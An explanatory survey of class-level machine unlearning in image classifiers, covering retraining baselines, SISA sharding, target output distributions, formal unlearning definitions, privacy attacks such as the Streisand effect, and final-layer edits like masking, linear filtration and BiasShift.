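# Class-Level Machine Unlearning in Image Classifiers

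## What it means to remove a class from a trained classifier

Class-level unlearning means changing a trained image classifier so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on one or more whole categories of images, while still recognising the rest. It is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) introduces the problem with a story in which the digit 6, uneasy that machines recognise it everywhere, wants its identity removed from every digit-recognition system. The digit 9 has already made a similar demand, and the systems now return nine scores instead of ten, so they label a picture of a 9 as some digit from 0 to 8. The 6 wonders whether that is enough, since a system could still hold information about 9s without revealing it in its answers.

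### How a classifier names an image

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A deep network that sorts these photographs has two parts. Most of it is a long stack of layers that turns the pixels of an image $x$ into a vector of numbers, the features, written $\phi(x)$. After that comes the final layer, which holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one bias $b_k$ for each class $k$ and computes a score, the logit:

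$$z_k(x) = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$$

The bias does not depend on the image, so it acts as a fixed head start or handicap for its class. A function called softmax then turns the ten logits into ten probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x))}$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 0.6% for each of the others, so the model predicts cat.

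Training starts from random weights. For each training image with correct label $y$, the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y(x)$ measures how badly the model did. In the example it is 0.17 if the label is cat and 2.17 if the label is dog. Gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data. All the layers learn together, so what the network has learned about cats is not stored in a separate set of weights. A filter that responds to fur also helps with dogs and deer. Deleting the cat photographs from the disk does not change the weights, and unlearning them is hard because, as Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, every training example can affect every parameter in many popular learning algorithms.

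### The retrained model as reference

The forget class is the class to be removed, and all its training images make up the forget set. The other classes are the retained classes, and their training images make up the retain set. If the forget class is cats in CIFAR-10, the forget set has 5,000 images and the retain set has 45,000. The original model is the classifier trained on all 50,000 images, and the retrained model is one trained from scratch on only the retain set.

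Researchers judge unlearning against the retrained model because it was trained without any cat photographs. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes retraining as a way to certify to data owners that their data has been removed. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, so the reference is strictly a family of possible models.

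This reference model can still contain information that applies to cats, because a network trained on dogs, deer and horses learns features such as fur and four legs without any cat images. Golatkar and colleagues make the same point with faces, noting that anyone can guess that a deleted face probably had two eyes. Unlearning should remove the additional information that only the forget set could have supplied.

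The objection to retraining is that it takes too long. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,972 seconds, or 33 minutes, to retrain ResNet-18, a widely used network of moderate size, without one CIFAR-10 class. The same job took 15,776 seconds, over four hours, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Seven existing unlearning methods took between 29 and 314 seconds on CIFAR-10 and between 43 and 1,217 seconds on Tiny ImageNet. A single half-hour run is manageable, but industrial models are far larger, and an operator who retrains for every deletion request must repeat the full process whenever one arrives.

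### Why anyone would remove a whole class

The clearest case is a face recogniser in which each class is one person. Baumhauer and colleagues assume that a single individual owns all the training data of a class, as can happen in biometrics. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) trains a recogniser on 200 people from the VGGFace2 collection, with 400 photographs of each, and then tries to remove one person, who accounts for half a percent of the training data.

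European law can create pressure to erase personal data from trained models. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges data controllers to erase personal data without undue delay when one of several grounds applies. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists among these grounds unlawful processing and the withdrawal of consent where no other lawful basis remains. Trained models can be affected because, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) warns in its opinion on AI models, attackers may infer from a model which personal data its training set contained. Velli (2024), commenting on that opinion, notes that people can request erasure of unlawfully processed data and authorities can order it, though erasure may be technically complex for an AI model.

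This right attaches to a person and that person's data, so it calls for removing a class only when the class represents one person. A model inversion attack can expose that person. The attacker searches for an input that the model scores highly for a chosen class, and the result resembles an average of the class. That average identifies nobody when the class is "ship", but it can be a recognisable face when the class consists of one person's portraits. Baumhauer and colleagues reconstructed such a face from a toy model trained on four people.

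Many face systems compare the feature vectors of two photographs to decide whether both show the same person, rather than assigning a label from a fixed list. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) extends the forgetting of whole identities to such systems, and *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) sets the goal of making the system unable to verify the chosen people. These systems have no output label to suppress, so unlearning has to change the features themselves.

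Besides protecting privacy, an operator may want to remove a class because its images are harmful or mislabelled. The motive affects how much forgetting is enough. Bourtoule and colleagues note that their privacy guarantee is far stricter than needed to undo the damage from poisoned training data, where recovering the lost accuracy would be enough. Similarly, someone who only wants a faulty label out of the results may be satisfied with a model that no longer predicts the class, while a person whose face was the class has reason to want more thorough forgetting.

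### Deleting a class and deleting scattered images

Unlearning can also target individual images or visual styles. *Train Once, Forget Precisely* (2025) presents a method meant for both, as well as for whole classes, and gives background colour as an example of a style. Removing individual images is the most common alternative to class removal in the literature, and it has a different criterion for success. If 100 photographs of cats are removed and 4,900 stay, the model should still recognise cats, including those in most of the 100 removed photographs, because it can learn what a cat looks like from the rest.

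Golatkar and colleagues compared removing a whole class with removing only some of its images, using a small convolutional network first trained on a related dataset. After retraining without one CIFAR-10 class, the network misclassified 100% of that class's images. After retraining without 100 images of a class, it misclassified only 19.3% of them, not far from its 14.6% error on test images. The pattern was the same on a set of ten celebrities' faces, where the error was 100% on a removed person but 15.3% on 100 removed photographs of one person.

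An algorithm that made the model misclassify all 100 scattered images would therefore have done the wrong thing, and the error rate would reveal it. This check is much less useful when the forget set is a whole class. The retrained model has zero accuracy on that class because its training never rewarded the label, but any intervention that blocks the label also produces zero accuracy, regardless of what earlier layers still encode about the class.

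### The usual datasets and networks

Most experiments use four public datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training images | Training images per class | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 60,000 | about 6,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
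| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64, colour | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. The most common network is ResNet-18, a convolutional network of 18 layers with shortcut connections that let signals skip some layers. Some researchers also use small vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The datasets differ in difficulty. Before any unlearning, Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-18 models correctly labelled 95.5% of the retained classes' test images on CIFAR-10, 76.5% on CIFAR-100 and 65.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

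All of these datasets are small by current standards. The full ImageNet collection has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. The small size makes it practical for researchers to train the reference model and compare against it, but it also means that most of the evidence comes from settings where unlearning is least needed.

### Exact unlearning by retraining less

Approximate unlearning edits the original model to bring it close to the retrained one. Exact unlearning is stricter and requires a model that training without the forget set could equally well have produced. The best-known exact scheme is SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), by Bourtoule and colleagues, which saves time by limiting in advance how far any one image's influence can spread.

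The operator divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model independently on each. Each shard is divided into slices, which the operator adds to training one at a time, saving the model's weights before each new slice. The models classify an image by voting. Each image is used to train only one model, so deleting an image requires retraining only that model. The operator restores the weights saved just before the image's slice was added, removes the image, and resumes training from there.

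With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method ran 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points because each shard had too few examples of each class, although starting from a pre-trained network can recover much of such a loss.

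The savings vanish when requests become numerous, roughly beyond three times the number of shards, and a whole class is thousands of requests at once. Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of images to retrain on, for $K$ deletions from $N$ images in $S$ shards, as

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right) - K$$

For one CIFAR-10 class, $N$ = 50,000, $S$ = 20 and $K$ = 5,000. The chance that a given shard contains none of the removed images, $(1 - 1/S)^K$, is less than $10^{-100}$, so the formula gives 45,000, the entire retain set. Slicing does not help either, because a class spread evenly through the data appears in the first slice of every shard.

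*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) assigns each CIFAR-10 class to a single shard and, where sizes allow, a single slice, instead of spreading it across several. In the two-shard version, each shard model learns five classes. Removing "dog" then requires restoring the weights saved before training on dog images began and repeating only the later slices of that shard.

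A network trained on its classes one after another tends to become less accurate on the early ones, so training on each new slice also replays 30% of the images from earlier slices. Because each shard model is trained on only half of the classes, a small additional network, the gate, sends each image to one of them.

With two shards and three slices, retraining after the removal of a class took 17.33 seconds on average, against 69.86 seconds for an ordinary network. The sharded system was less accurate, scoring 73.12% before the removal and 70.12% after it, while the ordinary network scored 81.67% and 75.78%. The scores after removal understate accuracy on the retained classes, because the test set still contained the deleted class and every image of it counted as an error. If that class made up a tenth of the test images, the two systems correctly labelled about 78% and 84% of the images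 from the retained classes. The gap before removal matters more, because it affects the operator from the start, even if no one ever requests a removal.

Mahi and colleagues call the result exact unlearning, a description that is fair for the shard models but questionable for the gate. The gate was trained on images of every class, with the shard number as the label, and the procedure does not change it when a class is removed. They argue that the gate stores only shard-level information. But it learned where to send dog images by training on dog images, and Bourtoule and colleagues had warned that any component trained on the data to combine the shard models may itself need unlearning. Without the gate, the system avoids this problem, but its accuracy is only 66.19% before removal and 61.39% after. The evidence for exactness is also weak. It consists of a table of predictions in which "dog"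 never appears, and a model that had only its "dog" label blocked could produce the same kind of table. The experiments cover only CIFAR-10.

A more basic limit of both versions of SISA is that the operator must choose them before training begins. A classifier trained in the ordinary way has no shards to isolate or saved weights to return to, so the operator must use either full retraining or an approximate method.

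## What the model should output for images of the forgotten class

An operator using an approximate unlearning method needs a target for the model's output on images of the forgotten class. After an edit removes automobiles from a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, the model still returns a set of probabilities for any photograph of an automobile. Researchers disagree about what those probabilities should be.

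### The candidate targets on one photograph

Suppose the original model gives a photograph of an automobile a probability of 0.90 for automobile, 0.07 for truck, 0.02 for ship and 0.01 for the other seven classes together. The loosest target is for the model never to label an automobile photograph "automobile", which means a forget accuracy of 0%. Because this target constrains only the top label, an output of 0.52 for truck and 0.48 for automobile would meet it, although the model plainly still detects the automobile.

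Another target is chance-level accuracy, 10% with ten classes, on the reasoning that a model with no knowledge of automobiles should do no better than guessing. A related target is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 0.10. A model can nearly match the uniform distribution and still be far from chance accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If a model gave automobile 0.109 and every other class 0.099 for each automobile image, its output would be almost uniform, but it would score 100% on the forget class.

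The remaining candidate is the output of the retrained model. Nobody knows it without retraining, but the original model offers an estimate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, describe a renormalised target, which sets the probability of the forgotten class $f$ to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(f \mid x)} \quad (y \neq f), \qquad \tilde p(f \mid x) = 0$$

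In the example, the retained classes have a combined probability of 0.10, so dividing each of their probabilities by 0.10 gives 0.70 for truck, 0.20 for ship and a combined 0.10 for the other seven.

| Output for the photograph | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Other seven together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Never "automobile" | anything but the top score | free | free | free |
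| Chance-level accuracy | top score on one photograph in ten | free | free | free |
| Uniform over ten classes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Uniform over the nine retained classes | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Renormalised | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Retrained model | close to 0 | usually the top score | known only after retraining | known only after retraining |

### Retrained models send forgotten images to similar classes

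The last row is based on observations of retrained models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that it labelled most automobile images as trucks. They repeated this for each of the ten classes, and each retrained model assigned most images of the missing class to a few similar classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples*, saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100. A model trained without the rabbit class assigned about 82% of rabbit images to three of the 99 remaining classes: 37% to hamster, 26% to mouse and 19% to squirrel.

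A classifier that was never trained on automobiles and has no "unknown" option should label them as trucks. It has learned to separate trucks from ships, frogs and horses, and an automobile has wheels and windows, so it falls on the truck side of nearly every boundary. A model can therefore give confident, predictable answers for a class it has learned nothing about.

Chance-level accuracy on the forgotten class differs from the accuracy of a model retrained without that class. When Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with random labels on the forgotten class, it misclassified 88.1% of those images, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. Their retrained network misclassified all of them.

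The uniform target is further off. *WSS-CL* presents it as the goal of unlearning: *WSS-CL* (2025) trains the model towards equal probabilities on forget images in order to cancel any leaning towards particular classes. Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, describe the same target as maximum uncertainty. Both measure the distance to it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

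$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The distance is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. For a uniform $q$ over $K$ classes, it equals $\log K - H(p)$, where $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out $p$ is. It therefore can't exceed $\log K$, or 2.30 for ten classes. This limit is useful in practice because an algorithm that simply raises the loss on forget images has no such limit and can wreck the network.

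In the automobile example, the original output is 1.88 from uniform and the renormalised output is 1.31 from it. A model that moved to uniform would go far past the renormalised output, and the retrained model's outputs are usually even less uniform than that. Khosrowshahli and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question for whole classes, because they removed random images.

Some researchers have looked for a more realistic reference than the uniform distribution. *PURGE* (2026) averages the original model's outputs over the retain set and trains the model towards that average on forget images, to make its outputs statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model's. When the forget set is a class, however, this average is nearly uniform over the retained classes. The original model fits its training images almost perfectly, so averaging over nine classes of equal size gives each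 a probability of about 0.11, which does not reflect the resemblance between automobiles and trucks. Khosrowshahli and colleagues also propose an average, taken over held-out images, and a balanced held-out set would flatten it in the same way.

The renormalised target still reflects which remaining classes each image resembles, since it comes from the original model's output for that image. However, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that it gives too little weight to the nearest class. In their plots for automobile and frog, the retrained model favoured a few similar classes much more strongly than the target does.

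The training loss may explain this. On an automobile image, gradient descent pushes down each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability, so in the example it pushes truck down three and a half times as hard as ship. This happens throughout the original model's training but not during retraining, which leaves out automobile images. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues correct for the shortfall with tilted reweighting, which shifts extra probability to similar classes.

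The size of the shortfall may depend on the network. Baumhauer and colleagues removed the airplane class from small convolutional networks that were about 69% accurate, using a method that gives the same probabilities as renormalising. Averaged over 100 networks, these probabilities closely matched those of networks retrained without airplanes. Perhaps weaker networks suppress the runner-up classes less, though averages can also hide differences on individual images.

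### Same models or same outputs

Matching one photograph is not a definition. Because the reference is a family of possible models, Baumhauer and colleagues state their two definitions in terms of probability distributions. Let $A(D)$ be the model that training produces from the full dataset $D$, and $A'(D_r)$ the model that training produces from the retain set $D_r$, with one output fewer. An operation $U$ *unlearns* the class if

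$$U(A(D)) \overset{d}{=} A'(D_r)$$

where the sign means "has the same probability distribution as". Someone who repeated both procedures many times and inspected all the weights would find no statistical difference between the two collections of models.

Because nobody yet understands well how networks store what they learn, Baumhauer and colleagues considered this possibly out of reach and added a weaker version. Let $h_u = U(A(D))$ and $h_r = A'(D_r)$, and let $X$ be a random image from the original mix of classes, automobiles included. The operation *weakly unlearns* the class if the logits have the same distribution:

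$$h_u(X) \overset{d}{=} h_r(X)$$

Any operation that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one, but not the other way round. Taken literally, the weak definition concerns only the overall distribution of logits, not the logits for each image. Baumhauer and colleagues used a stricter test in their experiments, comparing the outputs for each class separately.

They also give an example of how an operator could satisfy the weak definition in bad faith. The operator trains a new model $h'$ without the deleted data, then delivers the pair $h'' = (h, h')$, where $h$ is the untouched original and only $h'$ produces the output, so $h''(x) = h'(x)$. This pair satisfies the definition even though the operator has deleted nothing. They conclude that the weak definition applies only to people acting in good faith. A less contrived version of this gap can arise inside a single network. *Erased,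 but Not Gone* (2026) stresses that success at the output does not guarantee that the hidden layers resemble those of a retrained model.

Exact equality is a lot to ask of an approximate method, so theorists allow some slack. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual form, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. For every set $R$ of possible models, it requires

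$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D)) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no collection of models may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Setting both numbers to zero brings back the strong definition.

### No readout of the weights can tell the difference

Golatkar and colleagues start from an attacker instead. The attacker holds the weights $w$ and computes some function of them, a readout $f(w)$. It might be the accuracy on automobiles, the time the network needs to relearn them, or something far more elaborate. The operator applies a scrubbing function $S$ to the weights before releasing them. Scrubbing is optimal for the readout $f$ if there is another function $S_0$, which does not depend on the forget set, such that

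$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D) \,\big\|\, P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) = 0$$

The condition compares the possible readouts from a model trained on all the data and then scrubbed with those from a model trained without the forget set. If $S_0$ exists, it certifies that the readout could just as well have come from the second kind of model, so an attacker who relies on that readout cannot beat chance at guessing whether training included the class.

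Golatkar and colleagues prove that this divergence, averaged over possible forget sets, is an upper bound on the information, in Shannon's sense, that a readout can reveal about any attribute of the forgotten data. Since no operator can list every readout an attacker might try, a second result matters more in practice:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid D) \,\big\|\, P(f(S_0(w)) \mid D_r)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w) \mid D) \,\big\|\, P(S_0(w) \mid D_r)\big)$$

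Processing the weights cannot create a difference that the weights do not contain. If the operator makes the right-hand side small, the difference is small for every readout, including one that searches the delivered files for a hidden copy of the original model.

Setting every weight to the same constant satisfies the condition but destroys the classifier, so Golatkar and colleagues minimise the loss on the retain set plus $\lambda$ times the divergence, where $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. They also concede that the bound guards against an attacker with unlimited resources, who could simulate every possible training run. Real attackers are weaker, so a network could fail this standard while leaking little information to any of them.

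### Doubts about the retrained reference

All these definitions use retraining as the standard. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports two objections to it. First, training on two datasets with no images in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so having particular weights does not prove that the forgotten data had no influence. Second, retraining with different settings produces different models, so unlearning may have succeeded even if the result doesn't match a particular retrained model. Both objections apply to comparisons of single models. They are weaker against a definition that compares the distributions of models two procedures produce, provided everyone agrees on the training settings.

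Matching a retrained model is harder when training happens in stages, because the result of unlearning can depend on their order. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied linear regression models with more parameters than data points, trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. They proved that if both models then unlearn by raising the loss on the same forget set, the gap between their predictions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they cannot both match the same retrained model. In language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the order of the training stages also changed how much mathematical ability the models lost during unlearning.

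Image classifiers are also often trained in stages, with pre-training followed by fine-tuning, but Yu and colleagues did not test any. Their theorem applies only to algorithms that rely solely on gradients from the forget set, and it assumes a single reference model for both training histories. An operator who knows the order of the stages could retrain in that order and use the result as the reference.

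### The Streisand effect

If the unlearned model's outputs for forgotten images differ from the retrained model's, the difference can make those images easier to identify. Researchers call this the Streisand effect. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which presents findings from an unlearning competition, defines it as a sample becoming more noticeable after unlearning, and thus more exposed to attack.

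Golatkar and colleagues showed this effect by plotting the entropy of a network's outputs. The original network was as confident on the forget set as on the rest of its training data, and the retrained network was less confident. After fine-tuning with random labels, the entropies on the forget set clustered tightly around the value for random guessing, which ordinary training would not produce. They warn that such a network may reveal more about the forgotten data than the original did.

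An attacker could easily exploit uniform outputs. Suppose a face recogniser has been trained to give them for one deleted person. Strangers' faces get uneven outputs, because each stranger resembles some enrolled people more than others. The attacker submits photographs of many people and looks for the person whose photographs always get uniform outputs. That person was in the training data and has since been removed, which may be what they wanted to keep private. A renormalised output is less conspicuous, but the class membership attack that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues devised can exploit even an output that fails to favour the nearest class.

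### Choosing a target to fit the purpose

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that what counts as forgetting should depend on the purpose. For privacy, the error on forgotten data should match that of a model retrained without it, since a higher error can reveal the deletion. For removing harmful biases, the error should be as high as possible. When the forgotten data is a whole class, both purposes call for the same error, because the retrained model's error on that class is already 100%. The choice of purpose then affects the rest of the output, which accuracy doesn't measure.

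When the forgotten class is one person's face, protecting that person requires the unlearned model to match the retrained model's full pattern of outputs. This may be enough if outsiders can only query the system. If they can obtain the weights, only the strong definition or the readout condition addresses the risk.

When the aim is to remove a capability, preventing its use matters more than hiding the deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues separate "untraining", which reverses the effect of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes the whole concept behind them. The two coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept. Selecting images by label may miss some examples, because a photograph labelled "truck" may have an automobile in the background and would remain in the training data after the automobile class was removed. For this aim, a uniform output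 can even be preferable to matching a retrained model, since it shows the user that the model has no good answer, whereas a retrained model may confidently classify an automobile as a truck.

If a class is being forgotten because its images were mislabelled, the model should output their correct label. For example, it should output "truck" for trucks that were labelled "automobile". The operator should measure success by accuracy on correctly labelled images. A uniform output or a random wrong label would fail that test, even though either could reduce accuracy measured against the faulty labels to chance or below.

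## Changing only the final layer

The quickest way to stop a classifier from predicting "cat" is to remove its "cat" output. Softmax then divides the probability among the nine remaining classes in the same ratios as before, which is exactly the renormalised target. The earlier layers don't change, so they process cat photographs exactly as before.

### Deleting or masking the output

The operator can delete the class's weight vector and bias, or keep all ten outputs and mask one. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mask as a trivial baseline. The mask sets the class's weights to zero and its bias to −10,000, so its logit is −10,000 for any image and its probability rounds to zero. Applying it requires no images, only the position of the class in the label list. ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its final layer, so the mask changes 512 weights and one bias out of about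 11 million parameters. On accuracy alone, the masked network is about as close to a retrained network as those produced by real unlearning methods.

Deleting the weight vector for cats removes the information about which features indicate a cat. But the features themselves are unchanged, so anyone with the network and some cat photographs can train a new weight vector on them. Muizz and colleagues note that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those features, detects the class as well as it did before the deletion.

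*NOVO* (2025), which presents an unlearning method for vision transformers, argues that masking only discards predictions and doesn't solve the privacy problem. It also points out that one output may cover several kinds of image, such as cars, buses and trams under "vehicle", so an operator who deletes the output to remove trams also loses cars and buses. In the paper's test of deletion on sub-classes, accuracy on the retained data fell from 96.7% to 76.7%.

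### Linear filtration

Deletion also leaves a trace in the remaining logits, because the original training lowered them on images of the forgotten class. Baumhauer and colleagues correct for this with linear filtration, which transforms the logits and then merges the transformation into the final layer.

Suppose the operator wants to remove class 0 from $k$ classes.

1. For each class $j$, average the logits over some of its images to get a column $a_j$. Together the columns form the $k \times k$ matrix $A = (a_0 \mid a_1 \mid \dots \mid a_{k-1})$.
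2. Build a matrix $B$ by dropping the class-0 entry from every column and replacing what remains of the first column with a chosen vector $z$.
3. Compute the filter $F = BA^{-1}$, which turns each class's average logits into the matching column of $B$.
4. Replace the final weights $W$ with $FW$ and delete $W$.

A made-up classifier with three classes, automobile, truck and ship, shows the effect. Each column below holds the average logits for one kind of photograph, and each row belongs to one output:

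$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 & -2 \\ 2 & 6 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the automobile output is removed, automobile photographs have an average logit of 2 for truck and −2 for ship. Baumhauer and colleagues compare four choices of $z$, listed here with the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks after each.

| Choice | Rule for $z$ | $z$ in the example | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
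| Naive | keep the remaining logits, which amounts to plain deletion | (2, −2) | 69.2% |
| Normalising | shift them so that their mean equals the mean of the other columns | (4, 0) | 69.2% |
| Randomising | draw each entry from a standard normal distribution | random | 64.8% |
| Zeroing | set each entry to zero | (0, 0) | 65.7% |

The filters for the naive and normalising choices are

$$F_{\text{naive}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_{\text{norm}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & -0.1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

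They differ by the same amounts, (0.4, −0.1, 0.1), in both rows. Normalising therefore adds the same number to all of an image's remaining logits. This number is 2 for the average automobile and 0 for the average truck or ship. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the two methods give identical probabilities and labels. The same algebra holds for any number of classes, and it explains why normalising changed none of the labels in Baumhauer and colleagues' experiment.

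### Telling filtered networks from retrained ones

To test the filters, Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 small convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10 and 100 more without airplanes. They applied a filter to each network in the first group, then recorded the logits of all 200 on the test images. A second classifier learned from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether a set of logits came from a network that had seen airplanes, and they tested it on the other 30 of each kind. Its advantage is

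$$\alpha = 2\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

On airplane images, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an advantage of 0.609 against naive deletion (right about 80% of the time) and 0.146 against normalising (about 57%). Two other kinds of classifier showed a similar drop, while randomising and zeroing were no better than naive deletion. Normalising also needed few images, since averaging over ten per class was enough to bring the advantage down to 0.193.

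The gain was smaller on other datasets. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour advantage fell from 0.593 to 0.327. When Baumhauer and colleagues removed four people from a dataset of 40 people's faces, it fell only from 0.467 to 0.381, although deletion matters most for faces.

These detectors worked on raw logits, and normalising helps when a system releases them. It gives no extra protection against someone who sees only probabilities, as users of most classifiers do, because the two methods produce the same probabilities.

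Baumhauer and colleagues also tried model inversion on their toy network for four faces. After naive deletion, the reconstruction of the removed person looked almost unchanged. After normalising, it was badly distorted, while the other three faces stayed much the same. This difference presumably comes from the logits too. A few pictures from one toy network are weak evidence, and Baumhauer and colleagues call the method shallow and leave the inversion result for later study.

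### A filter outside the model

Linear filtration at least lets the operator delete the original final weights, whereas *MPRU* (Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues, 2025) leaves the whole model in place and processes its output probabilities. Its filter averages the model's outputs over the forget set, projects each new output onto the plane perpendicular to that average, and uses the result to set how much probability to move. It then divides the forgotten class's probability among the other classes in fixed proportions.

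When the original model confidently places a photograph in the forgotten class, the formula blends those fixed proportions and the renormalised output roughly equally. However, the published rule for the proportions divides by zero, because it projects the average output onto the plane perpendicular to itself and then divides by the size of the result. The code presumably uses a different rule.

On CIFAR-10, the filter took 0.009 seconds, while retraining took 201 seconds. When cats were the forgotten class, accuracy on the other classes was 95.1%, compared with 94.3% for the retrained network. The filter's outputs matched the retrained network's less closely on forgotten images (KL divergence of 0.67 to 0.95, depending on the class) than on retained images (0.13 to 0.22). Anyone who can access the model behind the filter has the original classifier, as in the bad-faith pair $(h, h')$ that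 satisfies weak unlearning.

### BiasShift, a change to one number

Zheng and colleagues go further in the direction of simplicity with BiasShift, which subtracts a constant $\beta$ from the forgotten class's bias:

$$b_c \leftarrow b_c - \beta$$

They offer it as a diagnostic to show how little a model must change to pass the usual tests. With $\beta = 15$ on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, forget accuracy fell from 93.20% to 0% in 0.018 seconds. Retain accuracy rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, above the retrained network's 95.67%, because the network could no longer mistake a retained image for the forgotten class. On CIFAR-100, $\beta = 25$ gave 0% forget accuracy and 76.56% retain accuracy.

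The cat photograph from the start shows why this works. Its logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Subtracting 15 from the cat bias lowers the cat logit to −10 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of dog becomes about 72%, each of the other eight classes gets 3.6%, and cat gets 0.00016%. Every image loses the same 15 points from its cat logit, so cat remains the top prediction only if its logit was more than 15 above every other logit.

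Adding 15 back to the cat bias returns the cat logit to 5 and restores the original network exactly. An attacker who has the weights but doesn't know the constant can set the cat bias to the average of the other biases. This restores the classifier almost perfectly, because the original cat bias differed from that average by about 0.03. A user without the weights can also reverse the edit if the probabilities are shown to enough decimal places, by multiplying the cat probability by $e^{15}$ and rescaling. Masking prevents both reversals because it wipes the weight vector and rounds the probability to zero.

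### Why training without a class lowers its bias

A low bias need not come from deliberate tampering. Zheng and colleagues show that ordinary training produces one whenever a class has an output but no images. For an image with true class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit $z_k$ gives $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the true class and $p_k$ if it is not. The bias enters the logit as a plain addition, so its gradient is the same:

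$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent moves each bias against its gradient. On the cat photograph, the gradient is about −0.16 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.006 for each of the other classes, so the cat bias rises and all the other biases fall.

In a full training set, cat images push the cat bias up and the other images push it down. The two balance when the average predicted probability of cat equals the share of cats in the data. Without cat images that share is zero, but softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every image pushes the cat bias down. The push weakens as the network learns not to predict cat, which helps explain why the bias ends up only slightly low. Momentum, weight decay and other training details can change how the bias moves during training.

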